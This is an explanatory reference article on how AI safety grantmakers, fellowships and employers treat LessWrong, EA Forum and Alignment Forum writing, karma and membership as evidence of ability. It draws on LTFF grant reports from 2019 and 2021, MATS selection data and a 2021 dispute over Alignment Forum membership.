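# Public forum writing as a hiring and grant signal in AI safety

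## Why funders and employers read forum posts

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the discussion takes place publicly on the websites LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Some of the people who award grants, fellowship places and jobs in the field read these sites, and newcomers often hear that they should publish their thinking there to help them enter the field. How useful that advice is depends on whether funders and employers study a post, glance at its score, or ignore it and rely on tests and references.

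### The forums and the bodies that choose people

LessWrong is the oldest of these venues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), founded it in 2009. According to Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the site was nearly inactive by 2016, and he began rebuilding it in 2017. His organisation, also called Lightcone Infrastructure, still runs it. The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower venue for alignment researchers. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment usually appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. Only members can post on the Alignment Forum without review, and there were 50 to 100 of them in August 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement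 concerned with how to do the most good, and AI safety is one of its subjects. "Forum writing" here means posts and comments published under a lasting account on any of these three forums.

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also accumulate karma from votes on what they publish, and their own votes count for more as it grows. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* says an ordinary vote adds one point if the voter is new and two if the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong vote", made by holding the click, adds one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, and as many as sixteen from someone with 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same figures. Five users with 1,000 karma can therefore add 30 points to a post with strong votes, as many as thirty newcomers can. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate karma scores. The EA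 Forum also lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect karma.

Among the bodies that choose people, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the smallest sums. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, and EA Funds opened a successor the same day. The successor offers individuals and new projects grants that are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to its *Transformative AI Fund* page.

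Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, works on a far larger scale. It reports having helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion across causes that include global health, farm animals and AI (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a ten-week research fellowship under experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection (MATS, 2026). Each mentor or group of mentors, called a stream, ranks its own applicants. Many mentors work at the safety employers that fellows hope to join, which MATS says include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit research group Redwood Research.

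### How posts became evidence

Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in a late 2025 fundraising post that a newcomer in 2017 would have needed more than 200 hours to learn alignment research from public material, if it was possible at all. Ideas spread through conversation among a few researchers, and the Alignment Forum was an attempt to make them available to outsiders. Its founders argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise such a field, but that a forum offers immediate publication, easy linking and ratings from many readers, which they likened to peer review. The field was also "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not agreed on the right questions and methods. Journal referees in such a field have little to rely on except personal judgement, and a forum at least lets outsiders see that judgement debated.

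In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reproduces, Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. The forums are therefore an obvious place for a grantmaker to find out how an unfamiliar applicant thinks about such an agenda.

Grantmakers did not know many of their applicants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers recall that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began. They single out the value of preserving a place where individuals can apply at any time without an introduction. Someone who applies that way may have no supervisor, no papers and no colleague whom the grantmaker knows. A forum post can give the grantmaker some of the information that these would otherwise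 provide.

A less flattering explanation is that the people who read the forums and the people who judged applications were often the same. The LTFF relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working hours in the field, including Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Such a manager comes across applicants' posts in ordinary reading, so the posts can have an effect even without a policy on forum writing. The arrangement also favours applicants who already write in the way this circle likes.

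Open Philanthropy's own surveys are sometimes cited in this discussion but bear on it only indirectly. It asked people whose work it thought promising what had influenced their careers, and about 200 answered in 2020 and 350 in 2023. In the later survey, about 40 respondents put LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, among their top four influences, while about 125 named the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Rose thought the results were good evidence of impact but warned that the survey had selected for people with good experiences. Even taken at face value, the answers don't separate the benefits of reading the forums from those of posting on them, and only posting could have put an applicant's work before a funder.

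### What a reader can and cannot learn from a post

By reading a long post carefully, a funder or employer can judge whether its conclusion follows, whether the author knows the earlier work and the standard objections, and whether they came up with the question themselves or picked a fashionable one. The comments can be more informative than the post because they show how the author responds to unexpected criticism. Several years of posts under one account are evidence of persistence and let readers compare the author's old predictions with what happened.

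Much of what a job requires does not show in a forum post. The reader cannot tell how long the post took to write, how heavily friends or a language model revised it, or whether the author can keep to a plan, work with colleagues or write code that runs. A lack of posts is even harder to interpret, because many able people never post, some because their employers do not allow it. Funders and employers therefore also use work tests, which are tasks that imitate the job, and ask applicants for writing samples, which are existing texts, published or not.

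### Signals and proxies

In economics, a signal is an observable action that carries credible information about a quality nobody can observe directly. In Michael Spence's standard account from 1973, the action must take less effort for able people than for others. Suppose that being taken for an able researcher is worth *B* hours of effort to an applicant, and that a good post takes an able applicant *a* hours and a less able one *b* hours. Only the able applicant will write the post when *a* < *B* < *b*, for example when *B* is 50, *a* is 20 and *b* is 100. High effort alone is not enough, because neither applicant would write a post that took them both 100 hours. If it took them both 20 hours, both would write it and the reader could not tell them apart. How hard a post is to write also depends on savings, free time and fluency in English, so a post that looks like a signal of ability may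 partly reflect those instead.

The best measurements of written signals come from the market for freelance programming. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the short proposals that programmers send to employers on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised the chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because its estimated correlation with the worker's ability was 0.55. Once language models were widely used, tailoring stopped predicting whether the hired worker would complete the job. In a simulation without the written signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

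Employers also came to rely more on reputation scores, which matters as much for the forums. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's launch of an automatic cover-letter writer in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. The researchers note that such a shift may favour established workers over newcomers. The effects may differ in size on forums, where a post's replies and its author's history provide more information than a cover letter. But forums also have reputation scores, which readers can use if they stop trusting the prose.

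Karma and Alignment Forum membership are proxies. Readers who use them instead of working through a post's argument are relying on other people's judgement, and those people may have been asking a different question. The proxies are attractive because they save time. Spending twenty minutes on one post from each of 2,200 applicants would take more than 700 hours.

Forum users disagree about how good a proxy karma is. In a 2025 EA Forum debate, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant called it an "imperfect but still very helpful measure" of a writer's usefulness to the community. Another replied that the highest totals go to people who comment a lot in keeping with the forum's tone. An earlier discussion, *Forum karma overrates some posts*, included the complaint that karma tracks appeal to the whole audience, so a sound technical post that few can follow scores low. One commenter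 said this produces many false negatives and few false positives. Another noted that, if votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same total as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, even though readers received the two very differently. A member of the forum's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said that karma exists mainly to order the front page. For funders and employers, high karma is therefore weak evidence in an author's favour, and low karma on a specialised post is hardly any evidence about the author.

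Even Lightcone, which runs the karma system, has used karma as evidence of quality. In November 2025 it held a residency called Inkhaven, where 41 writers had to publish every day. The organisers cited karma as evidence that the residents' posts were better than the rest of the site's. The roughly 212 posts by residents averaged 50 points, against 27.8 for the others. The organisers may be right, but some residents presumably already had readers, and the comparison does not separate the quality of a post from the size of its author's following.

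### Where writing enters a decision

Forum writing can bring a person to a funder's notice, help an application through screening, inform the final judgement, or count against its author. Discovery comes earliest and can happen without an application. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026, is distributing about $2 million of the LTFF's remaining money and lets its evaluators recommend people who never applied. For those people, evaluators have only public work and personal acquaintance to go on.

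Screeners are most tempted to rely on proxies because they have to cut a large pool of applicants quickly, and they may give a linked post a minute's attention or none. At the final stage, a mentor, grantmaker or hiring manager compares a few plausible candidates and has time to read, so the quality of a post's argument can matter more.

Writing can also count against its author, at any stage. Old posts and comments stay on an author's account, and the author cannot choose whether a selector finds the good work, a confused post or a bad-tempered comment. A newer risk is that selectors will suspect the text was written by AI. Lightcone Commons tags every application with a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. MATS found that its selection was implicitly penalising applicants for high Pangram scores, without an explicit enough policy on AI use. Both cases concern application text,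 but a selector could just as easily run a forum post through Pangram.

### Stated and recorded practice

An organization's stated practice is what it says it looks for. MATS, for example, tells prospective applicants that publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all help demonstrate research ability, and advises them to publish posts to build a track record and cultivate references. This advice doesn't show how often posts decide an application, or whether selectors read them at all. Recorded practice is what selectors used, as shown by explanations of their decisions, application forms, selection data and first-hand accounts.

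These records differ in strength. Data on a whole applicant pool are the best, because they include the people who failed and so allow a comparison. The explained decisions in payout reports, a grantmaker's public lists of grants, are second. The people who write these reports made the decisions and can say why, but they usually explain only the successes, and they write for donors after the fact. An application form shows that someone asked for a piece of writing, but not how much it mattered. First-hand accounts give detail found nowhere else, but successful applicants are more likely to write them and seldom know what decided the outcome. Advice pages are the weakest evidence that funders and employers use forum posts. The order can reverse in a particular case. For example, a large dataset that doesn't record forum posts is less informative about them than one candid paragraph from a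 grantmaker.

Selection data often come with a statistic called the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a measure scores a randomly drawn chosen applicant above a randomly drawn rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.0. Suppose selectors chose two applicants, who had scored 9 and 6 on a test, and rejected three, who had scored 7, 4 and 2. The chosen applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs of one chosen and one rejected applicant (all but 6 against 7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

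The AUC depends heavily on who is in the pool. If an earlier cut had removed everyone who scored below 5, only the 9, the 6 and the rejected 7 would remain, and the AUC would drop to 0.5 even though the test and the choices were the same. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a similar drop. The composite score for applicants to MATS's empirical research streams had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. MATS had used the composite to decide who got that far, which accounts for much of the higher number. "Chosen" here means that at least one stream ranked the applicant, so both figures measure agreement with the selectors, who may not have picked the people who went on to do the best research.

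## How Alignment Forum membership is given and what it shows

The Alignment Forum's administrators grant membership to decide who may choose what other alignment researchers read, not to assess candidates for jobs or grants. Membership might still attract a selector with hundreds of applications and little time, because it is the rarest mark of status a forum account can have.

### From a LessWrong post to an invitation

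A newcomer begins by posting or commenting about alignment on LessWrong, which many Alignment Forum members also read. If a member or administrator thinks the contribution suits the Alignment Forum, they promote it, and its author can then join the discussion of it there. According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, administrators watch both sites and may offer membership to someone whose contributions are repeatedly promoted, usually once several members are excited to see that person's work. The FAQ doesn't specify a minimum number of posts or a karma threshold.

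LessWrong displays two karma scores for a promoted post: a main score that combines karma from both sites, and a second score for the Alignment Forum alone. The Alignment Forum displays only the second. That score is based on members' votes, so it reflects the opinion of a much smaller and more specialised group. It may be a better guide to a technical post than LessWrong karma, although a few dozen voters from one fairly close circle are a small sample.

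Some members got in by other routes. In the forum's early years, a moderator reviewed a backlog of applications and approved three or four people. He was also willing to admit researchers whose alignment work he already knew, and people who had attended certain events. A member from that period may therefore have no record of promoted posts.

Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. A submission appears immediately on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can still edit it. Administrators review it within three days and decide whether to publish it on the Alignment Forum too. They take the reaction on LessWrong into account, and they give rejected authors an explanation of at least one sentence. Only members can still publish without review and promote other people's work to the forum.

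The estimate of 50 to 100 members comes from the same announcement, which also said the group would not grow quickly. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors were not members. In November 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's site still showed the 2021 rules and estimate, along with a reading list that users had called outdated years before and that an administrator had agreed to replace. The membership estimate may be just as outdated, and practice may no longer match the written rules. Lightcone Infrastructure still listed the forum among its projects in late 2025, though one administrator has talked of renaming it or even closing it.

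### Members as curators

In the FAQ, the answer to people who work on alignment professionally and assume they should be members is "Maybe but not definitely!" The bar is higher than doing alignment work for a living, even very good work, because any member can promote any LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum. Administrators therefore think of members as curators, and one compared membership to sitting on a conference committee or editing a journal.

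Good research is evidence that someone could judge other people's arguments well, but the two abilities differ. A researcher can run excellent experiments and have poor judgement about others' arguments, or no interest in reading them. An employer hiring someone to run experiments would be wrong to hold that against the applicant.

Few members do much curating. In a 2021 discussion, one member recalled promoting the occasional comment but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear curation described as part of the role. An administrator replied that a few users did almost all of it. Promotion therefore often reflects the opinion of a handful of people. Members' posts appear on the forum without anyone's approval, while a non-member's post appears because someone else chose it. A selector who treats an Alignment Forum link as a mark of quality would need to know whether a member wrote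 the post.

### The PhD student who applied three times

The best outsider's account of how membership works is a complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). Its author was a PhD student in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In August 2020 he began a long review of interpretability research, which eventually included summaries of 70 papers. Owen Shen, who was already a member, joined him in writing it.

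The student applied for membership twice in 2020, the second time with details of his research, and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested that the two post the review on LessWrong and have it promoted. They declined, since Shen could publish it on the Alignment Forum from his own account. The student applied a third time, explaining the collaboration, and again got no reply. Shen approached a moderator again the week before publication in April 2021, and the student finally learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong first.

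The review was posted under both names, but the student could not reply to comments on it, so Shen did. Shen then asked whether the review had changed the moderators' minds. A moderator said no, and it turned out that nobody was responsible for adding members. The moderator offered to raise this with the team, but soon wrote again that they were too busy to look into it for a few weeks and that the pair should try another moderator. The student then wrote his complaint.

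He argued that a forum closed to outsiders loses useful contributors, and that mainstream AI researchers, many of whom already thought the field's beliefs were fringe, would take the field less seriously if they learned the forum was closed. He also objected to LessWrong as the route to membership because he saw it as a site about rationality, with cultural and political associations that a safety researcher might not want. He did not want his review to appear only there.

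### What the administrators answered

An administrator apologised in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* and explained that the team does not answer applications individually. It keeps them as information for occasional rounds of invitations, and it basically never invites anyone without a long record of alignment work that it thinks is good. The application form did warn that the forum accepted very few new members, but he conceded that it could have been clearer about the rest. He attributed the poor communication to Shen's use of Facebook Messenger, where the moderator treated the requests as a chat among friends, and recommended the site's own chat button. A bug had prevented the student from answering comments on his own review, and the administrator promised to fix it.

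The administrator defended closed membership by citing what researchers had told the team when it set up the forum. Almost all of them said they would not take part in an open forum because they expected the quality to be low, so restricted access was nearly all of the forum's value to them. Everyone else could still join the discussion on LessWrong, where good comments were usually promoted to the forum within a day. Sharing a site with LessWrong also gave the forum enough regular readers to survive, whereas earlier alignment forums had failed. He accepted that the association carried some risk to the field's reputation but thought the risk worth taking. He rejected trial memberships because people whose trials failed would be angry and the team had no staff to run the trials.

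The administrator was also wary of a submission queue. He estimated that giving feedback on every item would take two or three full-time people, and said authors might spend dozens of hours on a post only to have it refused. The student replied that even a one-sentence reason would be better than none. Later in the discussion, the administrator outlined a queue in which posts would be published immediately on LessWrong and receive a decision within three days, with a one-sentence explanation. The forum introduced essentially this system that August.

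The queue resolved the student's complaint about publishing but did much less for his complaint about joining. He had asked for an acceptance rate or examples of records that had qualified, and the FAQ has neither. When he asked about his own record, the administrator said the team had reviewed it and decided he did not yet qualify. He would probably need more highly relevant papers or very good references. The student warned that a standard so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club. His own experience supports the worry, since a friend's messages got a reply and his three applications did not.

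The administrator also admitted that he might have a blind spot about the student's subject, interpretability. Researchers in that field could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so he did not see much of their work, and he thought he might later feel silly for having turned the student down. The forum's history may have contributed to this. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which was set up around 2015. Agent foundations is a mathematical branch of alignment with few journals of its own. The new forum's early users were open to experimental work, however. In a survey of 34 of them, on a scale from 1 (one such post a year) to 5 (a third of all posts), new theoretical research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Forecasting of advanced AI without special relevance to alignment scored only 2.2, so applicants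 for forecasting jobs had little chance of earning membership through the kind of work those jobs require.

### Membership in hiring and funding

A search found no funder, fellowship or employer that names Alignment Forum membership or karma as a criterion, and no applicant who credits either for a grant, a fellowship place or a job. The search covered vacancy notices and careers pages, the forum's own documentation, and forum discussions of membership and hiring.

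The nearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022) collects a debate about MIRI's "recommended path" to a research fellowship. According to critics in that debate, candidates had to attend a research workshop before applying. MIRI also suggested that candidates go to several meetings of a local study group and publish new ideas on its forums, which other commenters took to mean the Alignment Forum. The critics thought this was a lot of unpaid work to ask of people who could easily find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Candidates did not need to be members to contribute, however, because non-members' writing could be promoted to the forum.

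Contributions did not reliably get MIRI's attention either. One software engineer had technical posts accepted on the Alignment Forum about a problem MIRI had said it cared about. He waited months for MIRI to reply and then received a single dismissive sentence, while an ordinary software company hired him within a month of his first application. MIRI may have had good reasons, and one rejection is weak evidence, but his account is a first-hand report of Alignment Forum posts failing to help at the employer most likely to value them. Another commenter observed that Redwood Research, Anthropic and two other alignment organisations were hiring researchers at the time without officially requiring anyone to become an Alignment Forum regular.

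More recent notices look much the same. Google DeepMind advertised jobs in applied interpretability on the Alignment Forum, so its safety team expected suitable people to read the site. Its ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience and had done some hands-on interpretability research on language models. MIRI's *Careers* page for its technical governance team directs early-career researchers to MATS and similar mentoring programmes. That team does different work from the 2022 fellows, so the page does not show that MIRI changed its mind about forum contributions.

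Membership could still help informally, since a selector may notice it on a profile and think better of the applicant. It would be hard to separate this effect from that of the selector already knowing the applicant. In 2021 the members were researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and their collaborators. Some worked for organisations that hire and fund people in the field, and many had good jobs before they became members. If members do well in applications, the most likely explanation is that administrators invite people who are already established.

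### What membership certifies

An invitation shows that several active researchers value a person's work and that the administrators trust that person's taste. Because the bar is so high, most members probably know more than a little about alignment. But an invitation, like a forum post, gives an employer little evidence of practical abilities, which the administrators had no reason to look into. It also comes without a written assessment, so the employer cannot tell which work impressed the administrators. Peer review, by contrast, attaches a judgement to a particular paper, and *An Alignment Journal* (2026) announces a peer-reviewed journal for the field.

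The signal is also limited because few people are members. If six of the roughly 120 people who received MATS offers for summer 2026 had been Alignment Forum members, and none of the roughly 2,080 unsuccessful applicants had been, every member who applied would have succeeded. Yet the AUC of membership would be only 0.525, barely better than guessing, because membership would not distinguish the other 114 successful applicants from the unsuccessful ones. These member counts are invented, but any credential held by so few people has the same limitation.

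For the same reason, a selector should draw almost no conclusion from the lack of membership. The AI Alignment Forum aims to show researchers only material they will want to see, even if that leaves out some good work, and the student's case suggests that its invitations similarly leave out some suitable people. Someone who helped design the forum wrote in the 2021 discussion that standards for membership were high, and therefore opaque, because it is hard to know who is suitable. To compensate, the designers had tried to make membership matter as little as possible, though he thought they were failing. A funder or employer who used membership as a credential would make it matter more.

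## How the Long-Term Future Fund uses applicants' writing

The LTFF's managers often published their reasons for funding someone. Their explanations from 2019 to 2023 show that forum writing helped some applicants, usually alongside a recommendation or other work. The managers also funded several people based on conversations or a trusted colleague's recommendation, without mentioning any public writing.

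### From application to score

By 2023, each application had one manager in charge, called the principal investigator. In an appeal to donors that year, the Long-Term Future Fund explained that the investigator assessed a project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from -5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. The threshold then rose to 2.9 because the fund had more good applications and less money.

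If the investigator gives an application 4 and two colleagues give it 2 and 2.5, the average is 2.83, which would have met the threshold in early 2023 but not after July. Without the colleagues' scores, the investigator's 4 would have met all three thresholds.

Under this procedure, managers award no points specifically for writing, so a post matters only if it changes a manager's opinion of the applicant or the project. The investigator's opinion matters most. The scores would not reveal such an effect, because managers mainly judged whether an application would pass and took little care over the exact scores of clearly good or clearly bad applications.

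Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 (30%), with an average grant of $34,600. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, described a common type of borderline application. The applicant is finishing or has just finished a degree at an Ivy League or comparable university and wants to spend some months on independent research. A mentor may be keen on the project, but the managers are not. The applicant has joined a reading group or attended a conference and seems more able than average but not exceptional. Zhang would rate such an applicant more highly if they showed further signs of dedication, a longer record of relevant work or unusual talent. He did not mention forum posts, but a good series of them could presumably show any of the three.

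Zhang and his colleague Caleb Parikh also invented sample grants by blending real applications. They described the imaginary applicants by their degrees, jobs and occasionally recommendations, but never by what they had posted. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, they would have funded just a few of the projects, including one from a "highly-recommended" graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science. The descriptions are too short to show that posts didn't matter, and the managers warned that they had left out much of what they consider about an applicant.

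### What the form asked for

The Long-Term Future Fund's application form closed with the fund in August 2026. An older version, *EA Long Term Future Fund Application*, is still online but shows only a notice that it is out of date. A search found no public copy of the final form, so it is unclear whether the fund required links to earlier writing or a writing sample.

A reminder on the EA Forum includes part of an early application form. The form listed projects that the fund was open to supporting, including a few months of research on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy, leading to "a few blog posts or videos". This shows that the fund was willing to pay for posts, but not that it asked for applicants' earlier posts as evidence of ability.

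Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund could offer their writing. In 2019 Tegan McCaslin, who wanted to do independent research on AI forecasting, linked to a document about her first two projects. Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), linked to her EA Forum comments on what she knew about burnout. By 2023 the fund's eligibility rules called for evidence of the necessary skills, which could come from experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". Forum writing might qualify as experience, but the rules didn't mention it.

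The fund's application form was meant to be quick, but for one successful applicant it was a substantial piece of writing. After Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported on the late 2021 grants in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the head of EA Funds told readers that the form took less than an hour. One reader replied that an acquaintance who received a grant had probably spent more than 30 hours on it, including calls to get feedback and at least one complete rewrite.

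When the fund moved to year-round applications, EA Funds also invited people to suggest grants for others, though it expected to follow up on only a few suggestions. A reader who admired someone's posts could therefore suggest that person for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund later advertised its always-open form as a way to find grantees "without pre-existing networks", but the April 2019 grants show how much networks could still matter.

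### The grants of April 2019

The fullest explanations come from the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 that April. The managers chose grants through a mix of independent voting and discussion. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its explanation, so colleagues who voted for it may have had other reasons. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote 15 of the 23 explanations. He said he had tried to give his real reasons, even where other reasons would have been easier to defend in public.

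Forum writing most clearly helped Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who received $30,000. Turner worked on impact measures, which define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit the change. On LessWrong, he had reviewed many mathematics textbooks useful for alignment and asked readers what he should study. He had also started on open problems before finishing the background reading, and published his ideas early enough for others to criticise them. Habryka wanted many more people to enter the field this way.

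Turner's public record persuaded Habryka that Turner learned quickly and worked well, but not that the project was worth funding. On that question he mostly deferred to specialists. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems of alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. Others he trusted were excited about Turner's work, and Habryka wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one.

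Habryka relied more on a LessWrong post in assessing Vyacheslav Matyuhin, whose team received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. From the post, he concluded that the team was good at running events, that attendance and income were growing, and that the centre had largely paid for itself for four years. Few people in California could have inspected the centre, so a detailed post was a practical substitute. But it was the team's own description of its success, and Habryka said he would want more information before making further grants of this kind.

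Jacob L. received $27,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to build a platform that would give AI safety researchers access to skilled forecasters. Under one of three reasons for the grant, Habryka mentioned both Jacob's competent work as co-director of a conference and "some thoughtful essays on LessWrong", with links to four of them. Another reason was that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had already looked into the project and supported it. Jacob needed the fund only because of logistical trouble with other funders, and Habryka did not assess the application in detail.

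Ozzie Gooen, who asked for $70,000 to hire a software engineer for a forecasting site, went further than any other applicant in treating forum reception as a measure. He proposed to judge his short-term progress partly by user activity and "upvotes on LessWrong". Habryka's reasons for the grant did not include upvotes. He cited Guesstimate, an earlier program of Gooen's that he admired, and his impression of Gooen's judgement from frequent meetings. He also valued Gooen's practice of writing up his thinking, because other people could build on it even if the site failed.

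Habryka had a similar reason for supporting Lee, who received $20,000 to recover from burnout and test new projects. He did not know her well enough to judge her work on rationality, so he relied on favourable reviews from people he trusted. She had also begun publishing her thoughts on burnout and related subjects, and he thought more such writing would be a significant benefit of the grant.

A grantmaker can praise an applicant's writing but recommend a grant for other reasons, as Habryka did with McCaslin. He had read a little of her research, found the method of one post "quite exciting" and thought the rest thorough, but he stated that this brief assessment was not why he had recommended her $30,000. McCaslin had recently left the research group AI Impacts, and he wanted her to have time to look for the right job. He also thought it cheaper to help someone who had already shown skill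 and earned trust in the field than to find a newcomer. If she applied again in six months, he would read much more of her work.

She applied again and received $40,000 that November. By then she had worked with researchers Habryka trusted, and they spoke well of her. She had also sent the fund early drafts on technological forecasting and on how evolution compares with deep learning, which Habryka found promising. This time her writing counted, although she had not yet published it.

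Some grants rested on evidence that no outsider could check. Connor Flexman received $20,000 for independent research, mainly because Habryka, who lived in the same group house, recommended him. Habryka disclosed this and admitted that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence. He relied on his own impression, other people's opinions and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, who was going to work with Flexman. The managers noted such conflicts of interest in a shared spreadsheet, and the others considered whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote.

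The fund also gave $30,000 each to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo for theoretical research on AI safety. Alex Zhu, the manager who explained the grants, said he found all three researchers' directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Srinivasan had founded a company with Zhu. A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo, and MIRI staff were to judge the results of all three grants.

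A manager may learn more from a long conversation than from a post, since the manager can ask questions and notice where the other person gets stuck. But these conversations are only open to people the manager knows, and donors can't check them. Any donor could read Turner's textbook reviews and disagree with Habryka about them.

### Counting the reasons

The managers never counted how often each kind of evidence appeared in their explanations. The count below was made for this reference, and no one else has checked it. It covers the 23 grants of April 2019 and the 32 that Bergal and colleagues listed in December 2021. That list omits two of the fund's 34 grantees, at their request.

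A grant counts towards a category of evidence if its explanation mentions that kind of evidence, even briefly, as a point in favour of the applicant or their team. A grant can count in several categories, but only once in each.

- Public writing means posts, comments, essays and similar informal texts that the applicant had already published.
- Other output means any other past work, including software, events, jobs, academic papers and research reports. It also covers work that the manager praised without saying what form it took.
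- Recommendation means a favourable opinion from anyone outside the fund's management, including another funder's support.
- Personal acquaintance means a manager's own impression from meeting, interviewing, working with or living with the applicant.

Evidence that a manager expressly set aside, such as McCaslin's writing, does not count. Biographical details do not count if the manager gave the reasons separately. Academic degrees, the merits of the proposed project and the reputation of a partner or mentor do not fit any of the four categories.

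| Stated reason | April 2019 (23 grants) | December 2021 (32 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Public writing | 6 | 0 |
| Other output | 15 | 10 |
| Recommendation | 11 | 6 |
| Personal acquaintance | 6 | 1 |
| None of the four | 4 | 18 |

The six grants in the top row for 2019 went to Turner, Matyuhin, Jacob L., Gooen, Lee and MIRI. A stricter count could leave only four, excluding Lee, because Habryka was thinking mostly of what she might write next, and MIRI, because it is an institution and he credited it with much else besides well-known essays and books. All six also had other output, so public writing was never the only evidence in an applicant's favour. By contrast, Kunapuli and Srinivasan had only one of the four kinds of evidence, acquaintance, and a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard had only a recommendation.

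All six mentions of public writing are in Habryka's explanations, and none are in the eight by other managers. He may have valued forum writing more than his colleagues did, which would be natural for the person who runs LessWrong, or he may simply have read more of it. His explanations were also much longer, which left room for minor reasons that a colleague with less time would have omitted. Either way, the 2019 count is better evidence of one manager's reasons than of a fund policy.

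The zero for December 2021 is harder to interpret because ten of the 32 grants have only a one-line description of the project, with no reasons for funding it. If public writing had helped all ten of those applicants, its share would be 31%, compared with 26% in April 2019. The explanations mention only one forum post, and it was a product of the grant. A professor in New Zealand used the money to study which islands might survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun, and the findings appeared on the EA Forum.

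Even when the fund explains a grant, it may describe forum writing in vague terms. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, received $50,000 in that round from a private donor after the fund referred him. The responsible fund manager wrote only that Wentworth's AI safety work had consistently impressed him, so the grant counts as other output. Two years earlier, the fund had been much more specific about where that work had appeared.

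### The LessWrong authors who did not apply

Later in 2019, a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that hardly any of the individuals who received AI safety research grants in the fund's April and August rounds, apart from Turner and David Manheim, seemed to have much of an online presence. The commenter would have funded people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger, and asked the managers why their choices were so different.

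Habryka replied that the main reason was a lack of applications. He too was most excited about people who discussed alignment online, and he was usually pleased when an active contributor applied, but relatively few had. He said there might also be some disagreement about which contributions were signs of competence. Some of the grants came about because Zhu had spent a lot of time meeting people interested in alignment, and Habryka acknowledged that this selected for slightly different qualities. Given how few forum authors had applied, he thought the results were still pretty good.

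One of the five authors on the commenter's list had applied and been turned down. This author called the application low-effort and had said in it that the money wasn't really needed. It was also submitted without any public posts or references. A serious application was now on its way, this time with posts but still no references. The author suggested that people who write online may do so because they are isolated, whereas people with colleagues can get feedback over lunch and later have those colleagues vouch for them. If so, the applicants who depend most on forum writing are also the least likely to have the recommendations that supported so many of the April grants.

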